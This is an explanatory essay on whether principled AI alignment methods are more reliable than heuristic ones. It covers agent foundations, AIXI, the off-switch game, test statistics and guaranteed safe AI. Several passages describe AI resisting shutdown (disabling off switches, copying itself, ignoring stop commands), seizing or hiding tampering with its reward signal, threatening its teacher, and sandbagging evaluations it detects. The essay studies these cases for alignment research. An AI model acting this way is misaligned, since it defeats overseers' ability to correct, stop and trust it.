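# What makes an AI alignment approach principled, and whether principled methods are more reliable

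## What "principled" and "reliable" can mean

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) divides it into two problems, which are giving the system the right objective and designing it to avoid unintended behaviour even where the objective does not quite match its designer's intentions. Researchers have proposed many methods for both. They praise some as principled and dismiss others as hacks, usually on the assumption that principled methods fail less. To test that assumption against evidence, we first need to define "principled" and decide what counts as failing less.

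Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers train a network rather than writing rules for its behaviour. They choose a numerical score for how wrong an output is and feed the network examples. After each batch, a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly to lower the score. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, first learns this way to predict the next piece of text. Developers then train it further to behave well, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which moves the model towards outputs that people prefer.

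Developers can inspect every weight of a finished model, but they can't read from the weights what it will do with a new input. Anyone who trusts the model therefore either has seen it succeed many times or has some further reason to expect success. A method is heuristic if people keep it because it has worked in trials, without an accepted account of why. People choose a principled method for a stated reason beyond its past results, though they disagree about which reasons count.

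### The dispute over "messy" and "principled" AI

In early 2017 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, described a long disagreement between some of her colleagues and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) mentioned her account. The disagreement was about whether alignment researchers should focus on aligning "messy" AI, the kind produced by gradient descent or brute-force search, or on building "principled" AI based on theories similar to Bayesian probability theory, the mathematics of updating beliefs on evidence.

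Taylor listed the intuitions on each side. Her MIRI colleagues, whose programme is known as agent foundations, thought that things that look messy often have simple, undiscovered principles behind them. Her example was minimax, the procedure for games such as chess that picks the move whose worst outcome is least bad. If a system approximates such an idealised procedure, its designers can explain why it acts as it does. Christiano expected the details of good reasoning to be as hard to formalise as biology, and the success of deep learning supported his view. He also thought safety researchers, a small minority in AI, should look for ways to align whatever technology the rest of the field produced.

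Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, replied that this was a false dichotomy. She argued that to call alignment solved, researchers need a mathematical theory that defines an advanced AI and an aligned one, and a proof that some specific algorithm is aligned. By that standard, it hardly matters whether an algorithm is messy as long as people can prove it is aligned, and she doubted that the distinction meant anything. She would settle for a precise conjecture with a lot of evidence instead of a proof, such as the conjecture that P does not equal NP. Taylor agreed that the original question now looked like a false dichotomy. She now guessed that the two camps differed over whether to make aligned versions of existing algorithms or to invent new ones, and that either route would have to end in an argument for why the result is aligned.

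Christiano thought that a careful informal argument could sometimes be enough, provided that it kept track of what the training was optimising for. His example was a system that is intelligent only to the extent that it imitates intelligent people. Kosoy answered that such a system would have only human-level ability, and that the more it relied on heuristic learning, the more she would worry about a subtle error that distorted its values.

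Taylor used "principled" to describe where a design comes from. Kosoy's reply focused instead on what people can show about the design once they have it. A method can do well by either measure and badly by the other, and researchers use the word in at least two other ways.

### Four technical senses

A method can be principled because it follows from axioms or first principles. A cook scaling a recipe from four servings to ten can multiply every ingredient by 2.5 without trials, because the rule follows from proportion. But if the cook also multiplies the baking time by 2.5, the cake burns even though the arithmetic is correct, because baking time is not proportional to quantity. *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017) describes the most ambitious version of this approach for AI: a set of axioms that completely describe some aspect of reasoning, which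 researchers choose because the axioms are desirable in themselves or entail desirable properties.

Kosoy's sense instead involves a guarantee, which is a proved statement that a property holds whenever listed assumptions hold. For example, the last digit of a bank card number is calculated from the other digits by a fixed rule. A short proof shows that mistyping any single digit always makes the number fail this check, so a website can reject it at once. The proof assumes that only one digit is wrong. The check doesn't catch a customer who types 90 instead of 09, or a thief who uses a genuine number.

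Recent AI papers often use the word in this way. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) concerns an organisation that wants to release some of an AI system's answers automatically. Experts grade a sample of pilot answers, and a statistical procedure uses the grades to select a release rule. The guarantee has the form

P(b ≤ αr) ≥ 1 − δ

where r is the share of tasks on which the rule releases the AI's answer and b is the share on which it releases a wrong one. The ratio b/r is then the error rate among released answers. With α at 5% and δ at 10%, the organisation has at least a 90% chance of selecting a rule under which no more than one released answer in twenty is wrong. Nobody needs to know how the model arrives at its answers for this to hold, and the model itself may be as messy as any.

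A method can also be called principled because people understand the mechanism that makes it work. A bicycle mechanic knows that a rim brake stops the wheel by friction between rubber and metal, so she can predict that rain will lengthen the stopping distance, though she has no theorem about it and may never have measured it. By contrast, doctors prescribed aspirin from 1899 because it relieved pain, but pharmacologists didn't work out how it did so until 1971. The equivalent for AI is interpretability, the study of which computations inside a trained model produce its behaviour.

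Finally, "principled" can mean "not ad hoc". Both camps in Taylor's account expected that a patch for one failure would usually leave the underlying problem in place, and that the system would then find some other unintended solution. *MIRI's Approach*, an essay defending the institute's research, similarly argued that engineers without probability theory could have got fairly far with "half-formed ad-hoc replacements" for it. But they would have found it harder to build reliable algorithms, partly because they would have had no way to check which things a system starts out unable to learn.

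This is the weakest of the four senses. "If a device misbehaves, restart it" is a single rule for every fault, with no case-by-case patching. Most people who follow it could not derive it, prove anything about it or explain why it works.

Researchers do treat some of these meanings as one. For *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), three people read 100 abstracts and sorted the scientists' reasons for valuing a piece of work into ten categories. One category covers both understanding a phenomenon and grounding work in theory, so the scheme doesn't distinguish having a derivation from understanding a mechanism. Performance, generalizability and simplicity each have their own category, so the scheme does treat being well founded and working well as different merits.

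"Principled" also has a moral sense, which concerns the system's conduct. *Taking Principles Seriously* (2020) proposes that designers state principles from deontological ethics, the ethics of duties, in formal logic. Each principle yields a test proposition for any plan the system might adopt, and the plan is ethical only if observation shows the proposition to be true. A system that follows such rules is principled in the way a person can be. The method used to build it may still not be principled in the technical sense, because a developer can also train a model on a list of moral principles by trial and error alone.

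### Four measures of reliability

Reliability is how rarely a method fails under stated conditions, and a method that does well under one set of conditions may do badly under another. For example, a model that answers customers' questions must never disclose another customer's data, and a method may prevent such disclosures under some conditions but not others.

Its average performance is the share of ordinary requests that it handles without a leak. Most published test results are averages of this kind, which can hide how consistently a system performs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured AI agents (models that act through software tools) on twelve quantities apart from average accuracy. To measure one of these, consistency, they ran each task several times, took the success rate p on that task, and averaged (2p − 1)² over all tasks.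 An agent that always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the other half scores 1, while an agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. Both have an average accuracy of 50%, but a user can learn which tasks to hand over only with the first agent. Among the 15 models tested, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

Another question is how well a system performs under distribution shift, when its inputs differ from those it met in training or testing. For example, the company might open in a new country where customers write in a language that the tests left out. Rabanser and colleagues measure a mild form of this by rewording instructions or reordering the fields of a database, then dividing the new accuracy by the old. Taylor, explaining Christiano's outlook, described why large shifts are hard in principle. Statisticians can prove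 good guarantees when training inputs and later inputs come from the same distribution. But if a classifier can tell the two sets apart, they cannot determine from the training data alone which model will cope, because two models may agree on everything in training and differ arbitrarily elsewhere.

The worst case against an adversary is an even harsher standard, because an attacker searches for the one wording that makes the model disclose the data and then uses it every time. A model that leaks on one request in a billion has an almost perfect average but offers no protection once somebody finds that request. To measure this, testers need a threat model, a statement of what the adversary can do, such as how many attempts he gets and whether he can see the weights. Rabanser and colleagues left adversarial attacks out of their study, so a good score on their measures is not evidence of security.

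The remaining measure is whether people can foresee a method's failures. Rabanser and colleagues surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control, and concluded that a system that fails in expected ways is better than one that fails rarely but without warning. They test whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. For example, an agent should succeed on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. The equivalent for an alignment method is whether its developers know beforehand which conditions will make it fail. The check on card numbers does well on this measure because its designers know that it misses a swap of 09 and 90, so a bank can add another safeguard. A principled method's failures could be easier to foresee even if its average performance were no better, because a derivation or proof comes with a list of assumptions, and engineers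 can look for failures where those assumptions are false.

### What a clean test record can establish

Heuristic methods rely on trials, so it matters how much a run of successful trials can show. The standard answer is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out for medicine in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical note for surgeons, recommends the rule to anyone tempted to call an operation safe because no patient has yet had a complication.

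Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each use, and that testers run n independent tests. The chance that they see no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that luck has a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact formula for the bound at any confidence level c, 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n). It also gives the number of clean trials needed to bring the bound below 10%, 1% and 0.1%. The top three rows here show those numbers, and the remaining rows follow from the rule.

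| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the tests cannot exclude, at a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Ten thousand tests without a failure is a strong result by most standards, but it is consistent with anything from zero to 300 failures a day.

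Whether this is good enough depends on how common the failure is. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how much evidence a clean result provides on 520 harmful prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark. A clean result multiplies the odds that a model produces harmful output 0.5% of the time, rather than 1%, by about 14. For 0.05% rather than 0.1%, the factor is only about 1.3. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result at least doubles the odds of a rate half as high only if the higher rate is above about 14 in a million. Kaur concluded that larger benchmarks are the wrong tool for rarer harms, and that developers need another kind of evidence for them.

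All of these figures depend on assumptions. The textbook *Statistics for Business* requires independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability, and AI testing can break each of these requirements. Ten thousand rewordings of fifty requests are not independent trials, and neither is a second run of the same tests after a developer has patched the failures from the first. Sorting results into two outcomes requires a judge to decide what counts as a failure, and a stricter judge will find a higher failure rate. A constant probability requires that the inputs in use resemble the inputs in the tests. The bound therefore covers average performance on inputs like those tested, but not performance after a distribution shift or against an adversary who picks inputs on purpose. Kaur adds that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations that they detect, in which case even a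 test that carefully copies real use may not produce the same behaviour.

Testing therefore has its own theory, which industry has written into a standard. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2009) applies when a sample contains no defects. A well-run test is as principled, in the guarantee sense, as a theorem about the model, because both yield a proved statement under listed assumptions. A developer can thus know very precisely how often a heuristic method fails on familiar inputs without knowing why it works.

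Statisticians are still extending this theory. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) point out that new kinds of failure are a greater worry than those already seen, which developers can usually fix or plan for. They draw on an old problem in ecology, estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist meets belongs to a species she has not recorded. Their method puts an upper limit on the chance that the next output contains a new kind of failure, and updates that limit after every test.

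An ordinary bound is valid only if the developer fixes the number of tests in advance. Anyone who checks it after each test and stops when it looks good enough loses the guarantee. Li and colleagues' bound holds whenever the developer stops. They also note that a limit set without looking at the data or making assumptions about the inputs could never be lower than 100%. Their basic method assumes that test inputs are independent draws from the same distribution as real use. They can correct for a different mix of tasks, but only if the developer knows how real use will differ from the tests.

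## Deriving alignment from a theory of rational agents

If a system is more capable than its developers, it could find plans that nobody thought to test, so the developers may not know how real use will differ from the tests. MIRI's agent foundations programme aimed to give developers a reason for confidence besides test results, by developing a mathematical theory of ideal reasoning and decision-making. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the plan. It covered six problems, including how to reason about mathematical facts that would take too much computation to work out and how to design an agent that accepts correction. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists a supporting paper for each problem.

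### The case for first principles

Developers correct a present-day system by shutting it down and changing its code. Soares and Fallenstein doubted that developers could do this with a system smarter than people, because it could acquire new hardware or create other agents to act for it. It would also have a reason to resist, since an agent that lets people change its goal is unlikely to achieve the original one. Developers might therefore be unable to fix an error in its design.

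Nate Soares later compared such errors to a choice made in the early 1970s, when the designers of the C programming language marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. The choice looked minor, but programs that misjudge where a text ends can overwrite the memory next to it, and this is still a major source of security holes. The comparison shows that a small early decision can be hard to undo. But programmers have had fifty years to find and repair the damage, and the comparison doesn't show whether a capable AI would allow such repairs. Soares did not expect most serious flaws to end in catastrophe. He thought it more likely that the system would not work at all, or that its developers would easily see that it was misaligned.

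Testing might miss the remaining cases. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best, to search for a circuit that produces an oscillating signal. One of the resulting circuits used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio aerial and amplified a signal from a nearby computer instead of generating its own. *MIRI's Approach* points out that engineers who tested designs on a simulated board would not have noticed this weakness if their simulation left out radio waves.

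Developers could still patch each failure as they find it, but both camps in Taylor's account distrusted patches. Suppose an AI can achieve more by staying on, and its designer penalises it for disabling its shutdown button. Its best remaining plan may be to leave the button alone and start a copy on another machine. The general reason, according to the article *patch resistant*, is that the next-best plan after a blocked one is usually very similar to it. Soares and Fallenstein made the same objection to penalties for deception, arguing that an agent could still deceive people in ways the penalty's definition did not cover.

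In one historical case, a theory did replace endless patching. Early AI researchers tried to write logical rules for inferences such as "if the burglar alarm rings, there is probably a burglar". This rule needs an exception for earthquakes, which also set off alarms, and such exceptions multiplied. A Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with probabilities attached, handles them without a separate rule for each. Suppose that burglaries and earthquakes each happen on one day in a thousand and always set off the alarm. When it rings, the probability of a burglar rises to about 50%. News of an earthquake brings it back down to 0.1%.

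This is good evidence that the right theory can remove a whole class of errors. But the theory worked because the problem had a compact solution, and *patch resistant* attributes part of the difficulty of alignment to the lack of a compact solution for human values. Getting one aspect of our values right does not ensure that the others are right. The article expresses the hope that researchers can instead find a set of safety properties that have a simple core and are together good enough.

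Knowing an ideal algorithm is supposed to help even if nobody can run it. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last and a chess move does not. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible continuations. That tree is far too large to search, and it took 46 years to get from Shannon's paper to Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion. But programmers who know the ideal procedure can say what their shortcuts approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar understanding for AI, with a precise statement of the problem a system is meant to solve and an account of why that system should solve it.

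Soares looked for missing parts of the theory by asking what would remain unsolved if the task were much easier. His example was a program that runs on a computer the size of Jupiter and has the simple goal of making as much diamond as possible. We still could not write it. The program would need a world model, a description of its environment that lets it predict the results of its actions. It would also have to identify diamond in that model, even after replacing a model made of atoms with one made of quantum fields. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, compared such exercises to calculating a cannonball's orbit around a perfectly round Earth with no air. No rocket will follow that path, he argued, but someone who can't calculate it isn't ready to aim a rocket at the Moon.

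### AIXI, a complete description of an agent

In 2000, Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, an ideal algorithm for tasks with a numerical reward. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes AIXI as complete, because it fixes every choice that frameworks such as Bayesian statistics leave to the user.

In each cycle of interaction with its environment, AIXI takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r. It does not know how the environment works, so its hypotheses are all the computer programs that would have produced its past observations and rewards. It favors shorter programs, giving a program q that is ℓ(q) bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)). A 10-bit program therefore has eight times the weight of a 13-bit one. If only those two fit the evidence, AIXI gives them probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9. An action that earns 9 points if the shorter program is right,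 and nothing otherwise, then has an expected reward of 8 points.

Leaving out the ranges of the sums, the rule for the action in cycle k of a life lasting m cycles is

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum adds up the weights of the programs that fit a given history. The other sums average over what the environment might return, and each "max" picks the best action at that point. AIXI therefore plans like minimax, except that it averages over the possible responses instead of taking the worst one.

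Hutter derived AIXI from principles of probability and decision theory. Provably, no other agent earns more reward on average over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) stress in *From AGI to ASI* that this does not make AIXI the best agent in each individual environment. No one can run AIXI. A computer can at best produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on AIXI's choice. However, by 2012 a rough approximation had learned to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pacman without being given the rules.

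For alignment, AIXI is most useful as a source of predictions. The formula ranks plans only by the reward the agent receives, so it does not distinguish between doing a task well and altering the reward signal. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that agents of this kind would probably seize control of the signal, and that punishing them for trying would teach them to hide the attempt until they could succeed. Hutter thought AIXI would more likely leave its reward signal alone, because tampering would shorten its life and reduce its long-term total reward, though he listed threatening its teacher among the things it might do. Because AIXI is exactly defined, we can see that they read the formula the same way but disagree about the consequences of tampering.

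AIXI also shows how a proof can fail to apply to real AIs. AIXI considers only computable environments as hypotheses, but it is not itself computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that if the world contains a second AIXI, the first one's hypotheses don't include the true environment. For the same reason, AIXI cannot represent itself as part of the world. Any real AI, however, runs on hardware inside its environment and may meet other AIs. The 2025 work extends the theory to agents that can reason about others like themselves, and Genewein and colleagues say it addresses both problems.

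### Dewey's assessment and the replies

In 2017 Daniel Dewey led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that had funded MIRI. He accepted much of MIRI's argument, including that some design mistakes could be catastrophic, that people might be unable to intervene after a certain point, and that theories such as AIXI do not adequately describe how an AI should reason.

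His main objection was that he had found no case in which anyone had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one, or to design a system that avoided the problem. His strongest example was AIXI, which is very close to what MIRI wanted but had not proved applicable to real systems. He also suspected that any practical approximation would lose most of the properties that made the ideal version attractive. He acknowledged that there might be no successful cases because few people had tried.

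Dewey attached rough probabilities to his doubts:

- He gave about 25% to the theory applying to early advanced AI systems.
- After taking into account how few AI researchers supported it, he gave about 20% to a mature version significantly helping them build aligned systems, if little other alignment research took place.
- He thought it about 75% likely that other research was more promising, especially training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. This brought his final figure down to about 10%.

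These numbers are one informed person's judgement, and Dewey expected parts of the assessment to be wrong. The lack of support from researchers is also weaker evidence than it looks, since Dewey believed MIRI had made a significant advance in philosophical decision theory even though few professional philosophers had endorsed it. He still wanted some of the work to continue, partly because other funders were likely to neglect it.

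Soares replied that AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas that the field was already using. He thought that Bayes, Turing and Shannon were better examples of useful basic theory. They are, but they support only the more modest claim that theory can give engineers concepts for designing and checking many kinds of system, as probability theory does. Dewey had asked whether a complete description of an agent had ever improved one. Soares also said that MIRI expected a better general understanding to help with many failures at once, and did not expect each open problem to match a particular failure. This makes the programme's value hard to test before MIRI has that understanding.

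Nine years later, Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, argue that training a large network to predict text can be seen as a limited approximation of AIXI's method of prediction. They say this gives some theoretical support to the idea that current methods can go much further. But they also write that AIXI theory is not the main driver of modern AI, and that practical algorithms derived from it remain elusive. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which is not a guide to building an engine. Dewey had anticipated this kind of link between neural networks and ideal prediction. He doubted that it would help anyone understand how the networks might fail, and the newer argument is instead about how capable they can become.

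### Where the programmes stand

MIRI itself no longer prioritizes agent foundations. It moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy alignment research between 2017 and 2020, and later to policy and public communication. In June 2024 it parted with its agent foundations team, some of whom planned to continue independently. Abram Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) describes this as part of the institute's change of strategy. A commenter on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) found the decision odd, because MIRI wanted to halt the development of advanced AI and the commenter thought a halt was worth having only if somebody used the extra time for this kind of research.

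By 2026 MIRI's output was mostly about governance. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) reports six new papers from its Technical Governance Team, and in October MIRI updated a memo on Chinese statements about AI governance. An organisation may abandon a sound research programme because it expects to finish too late, so this shift does not refute the theory. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an employee called the former team "a slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. Those ideas influenced how researchers think, but that influence does not provide the repaired or better-designed system Dewey asked for.

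Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme, which she set out in 2018, still aims for a full theory but changes what has to be proved, usually to a bound on the regret of agents with limited computing power. Regret is the difference between the reward an agent earns and the reward it could have earned if it had known its environment from the start.

With Alexander Appel, she developed infra-Bayesianism, an approach for environments too complex for the agent to model exactly, which is also one of AIXI's difficulties. A hypothesis can be a partial law, such as "every second digit is 0", that leaves the other digits unspecified. The agent picks the policy whose worst-case result under that law is best. It can benefit from a regularity without describing the rest of the world. Kosoy's 2023 status report still listed central parts of the theory as open problems, so the programme has not yet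 been put to the test that Dewey proposed.

### Assistance games and the off switch

CHAI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, started from the narrower question of what an AI should optimise if its designers cannot write down what people want. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues described what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot are both rewarded according to the human's goal, but only the human knows what it is, so the robot has to infer it from what the human does. An AIXI-like agent may gain by tampering with its reward signal, but a robot in this game gains nothing by tampering with the evidence about the human's goal, because tampering would not change the goal itself.

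In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out when such a robot would let a person switch it off. Suppose the robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If it simply acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. It can also propose the action and let the human decide. A human who never errs allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot leaves the switch alone because the human knows whether the action is good and the robot does not, so it needs no separate rule about obedience.

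Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice at rate e in either case, the value of deferring is

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This falls below 2, the value of acting, once e exceeds 0.4. The threshold depends on the robot's confidence. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, where p is above one half, deferring is worth 10p − 10e and acting is worth 20p − 10. Deferring is therefore better only when the human's error rate is below 1 − p, the robot's estimate of the chance that the action is bad.

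| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to an error-free human | Human error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.1% |

The robot therefore has less incentive to accept shutdown as it becomes more certain. This is harmless if the robot is certain of the right thing, but MIRI objects that it may be certain of the wrong thing, which is known as the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is trying to satisfy a human preference that it is uncertain about, but that preference concerns only the colour. It can learn everything about colours and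 still want to make the paperclips.

Ryan Carey had shown in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that ordinary programming errors can have this effect. He constructed scenarios in which designers give the robot a faulty set of possible goals, and the robot then has no incentive to obey a shutdown command. To see how this can happen with the numbers above, suppose an action is harmful, but a design error makes the robot 99.9% confident that it is good. A human who is right 99% of the time tells the robot to stop. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the action is good fall from 999 to 1 to about 10 to 1, so the robot is still 91% confident that it should go ahead and attributes the command to human error.

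Carey's result doesn't contradict the original theorem. But the theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about possible goals are sound, and designers are most likely to get that part of the system wrong. People usually need an off switch because something has gone wrong, which is when the guarantee is weakest. Carey suggested that obedience to shutdown should depend on something smaller, such as one verified module that works even if the rest of the design is faulty.

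Researchers could solve assistance games only in very simple settings until Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues published *AssistanceZero* (2025). Their assistant helps a user build a structure in the video game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures the user has in mind. A neural network predicts the user's next actions and what would be rewarding, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses those predictions to plan. The assistant outperformed ones trained by imitation or by standard reinforcement learning. In a trial with human users, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building.

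This comes closer to what Dewey had asked for than anything derived from AIXI. The researchers began with a formal account of what a helpful agent should optimise, and the system they built from it worked better than the usual alternatives. But their experiments measured how well the assistant helped with building in a game where the designers had specified the possible goals. They did not test whether it would obey a command to stop if the user's real goal was not one of those specified. Carey found that the incentive to obey disappears in that situation.

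## Requiring a guarantee before deployment

The off-switch theorem describes an ideal robot and doesn't apply to one built with the wrong beliefs. Other researchers want a proof about the actual system a company plans to release. To them, an approach is principled if it yields a guarantee that outsiders can check, however the developers built the system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of approaches. Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, are also co-authors.

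Some researchers argue that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to demonstrate safety before deployment, as builders of aircraft and nuclear power plants do. They do not think a clean test record is enough. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users bypassed its safety measures within a day of its release.

### What a proof about a power grid covers

A guarantee of this kind has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The specification defines precisely which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is correct, the verifier either proves that the system meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

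Take a neural network that helps to run a power grid. European grids operate at 50 hertz (Hz). The frequency falls when customers use more power than the generators supply and rises when they use less, and large deviations can cause blackouts. Once a second, the network reads the deviation from 50 Hz, x, and orders a correction, u. A very simple world model is

x′ = x + u + d, where d is between −0.1 and 0.1

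Here x′ is the deviation one second later, and d is the change that customers and the weather cause during that second. The specification is that the deviation always stays between −0.5 and 0.5 Hz.

The verifier has to show that whenever x is between −0.5 and 0.5, x + u is between −0.4 and 0.4. Since d changes this sum by at most 0.1, the next deviation is also between −0.5 and 0.5. A grid that starts within the limits is therefore within them after one second, and the same argument applies to every later second.

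Testers can't try every value of x, so a verifier splits the range into small intervals. For each interval, it calculates the largest and smallest corrections the network could output, and it splits the interval again if the result is too imprecise. Suppose the network wrongly adds 0.05 Hz when the deviation is already 0.38 Hz. The deviation becomes 0.43 Hz, so the check fails even if no tester tried 0.38. If the check succeeds, the guarantee holds for any sequence of disturbances within the limits, including one chosen by an attacker.

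However, the proof takes several things for granted:

- No disturbance exceeds 0.1 Hz in a second, although the sudden loss of a large power station might cause a bigger one.
- The sensor reports the true frequency, and the generators carry out each correction in time.
- A steady frequency is all that people want from the grid.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. These are some of the steps on their scales:

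| Part | Weak version | Intermediate version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that human experts have audited | None, because the proof covers every possible world |
| Specification | The intuitions of human judges | A logical formula in which neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts | A complete statement of everything humans might want |
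| Verifier | Improvised tests | A search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

For a strong guarantee, they require a verifier that can at least quantify how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not checked.

### When the world model is wrong

The world may be too complicated for anyone to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can take this uncertainty into account. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe for n steps in the model should meet its specification in the real world with a probability of at least

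(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε for the grid controller is one in a million per second, the formula gives 99.6% for an hour, 91.7% for a day, about 7% for thirty days and practically zero for a year. The bound for a year is vacuous, meaning that it is true but too weak to exclude any outcome. The grid may well run safely all year, since an error in the model does not always cause a failure, but the proof gives no reason to expect it.

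Engineers also need evidence for the value of ε. By the rule of three, they would need three million seconds of records without an excessive disturbance, or about 35 days, to be 95% confident that fewer than one second in a million has one. This calculation assumes that the disturbances occur independently, but a storm can cause many in a row. The proof therefore replaces a statistical question about the network with one about the grid. This is often an improvement, because operators have long records of the grid and none of a new network. But those records may be a poor guide once the AI is in use. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations.

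Another response is to assume less. An accurate model of human behaviour would probably be too complex for anyone to understand, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for every behaviour within some range instead of predicting which will occur. The limits on d do this, since they don't specify when customers will switch on their kettles. But a wider range makes it harder to prove anything. If d could reach 0.6 Hz, no controller could meet the specification, because a deviation of 0.6 could follow even a perfect correction to zero.

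Operators can also watch for signs that the model is wrong. A monitor could detect a disturbance above 0.1 Hz and hand control to a simple backup system, since leaving the grid without a controller would be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited period and renewing approval only after another successful verification. This helps only if somebody notices errors in the model between approvals. Otherwise, 24 hourly guarantees of 99.6% still amount to a 91.7% guarantee for the day.

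Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to safety relies on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. That argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI carrying out one harmful plan only has to predict the effects of that plan, whereas the verifier's world model must cover every way the system could do harm.

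### Writing the specification

Suppose the grid controller can also disconnect customers. A controller that cuts off a hospital whenever demand rises would keep the frequency steady and pass the check. Engineers could add a rule about hospitals, but they would have to think of every such case in advance.

Engineers routinely write specifications for narrow systems, such as robots that must avoid collisions and the software in medical devices. It often helps to specify what the whole system does instead of what each part does. For example, engineers can formally define a collision, even though nobody can formally define what it means for a car's software to recognise a pedestrian. Dalrymple and colleagues think that several useful guarantees are achievable, such as a proof that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens.

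It is much harder to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network.

They could also use a proxy, something easier to measure that usually accompanies harm. But a proxy that works in ordinary situations may fail when a system optimises for it (Goodhart's law). For example, a hospital that wants shorter waits might count only the time after a patient registers. This works until staff start keeping patients outside the door to lower the figure. The better a system is at finding such loopholes, the more accurate its specification has to be, so specifications are hardest to write for the systems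 that most need a guarantee.

Dalrymple and colleagues reduce this pressure by requiring that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely. A frequency deviation of 0.4 Hz meets the grid specification as well as one of 0.1 Hz, so the system gains nothing by reducing the deviation further. However, a controller also trained to save money will tend to do so in any way the specification permits, including disconnecting the hospital.

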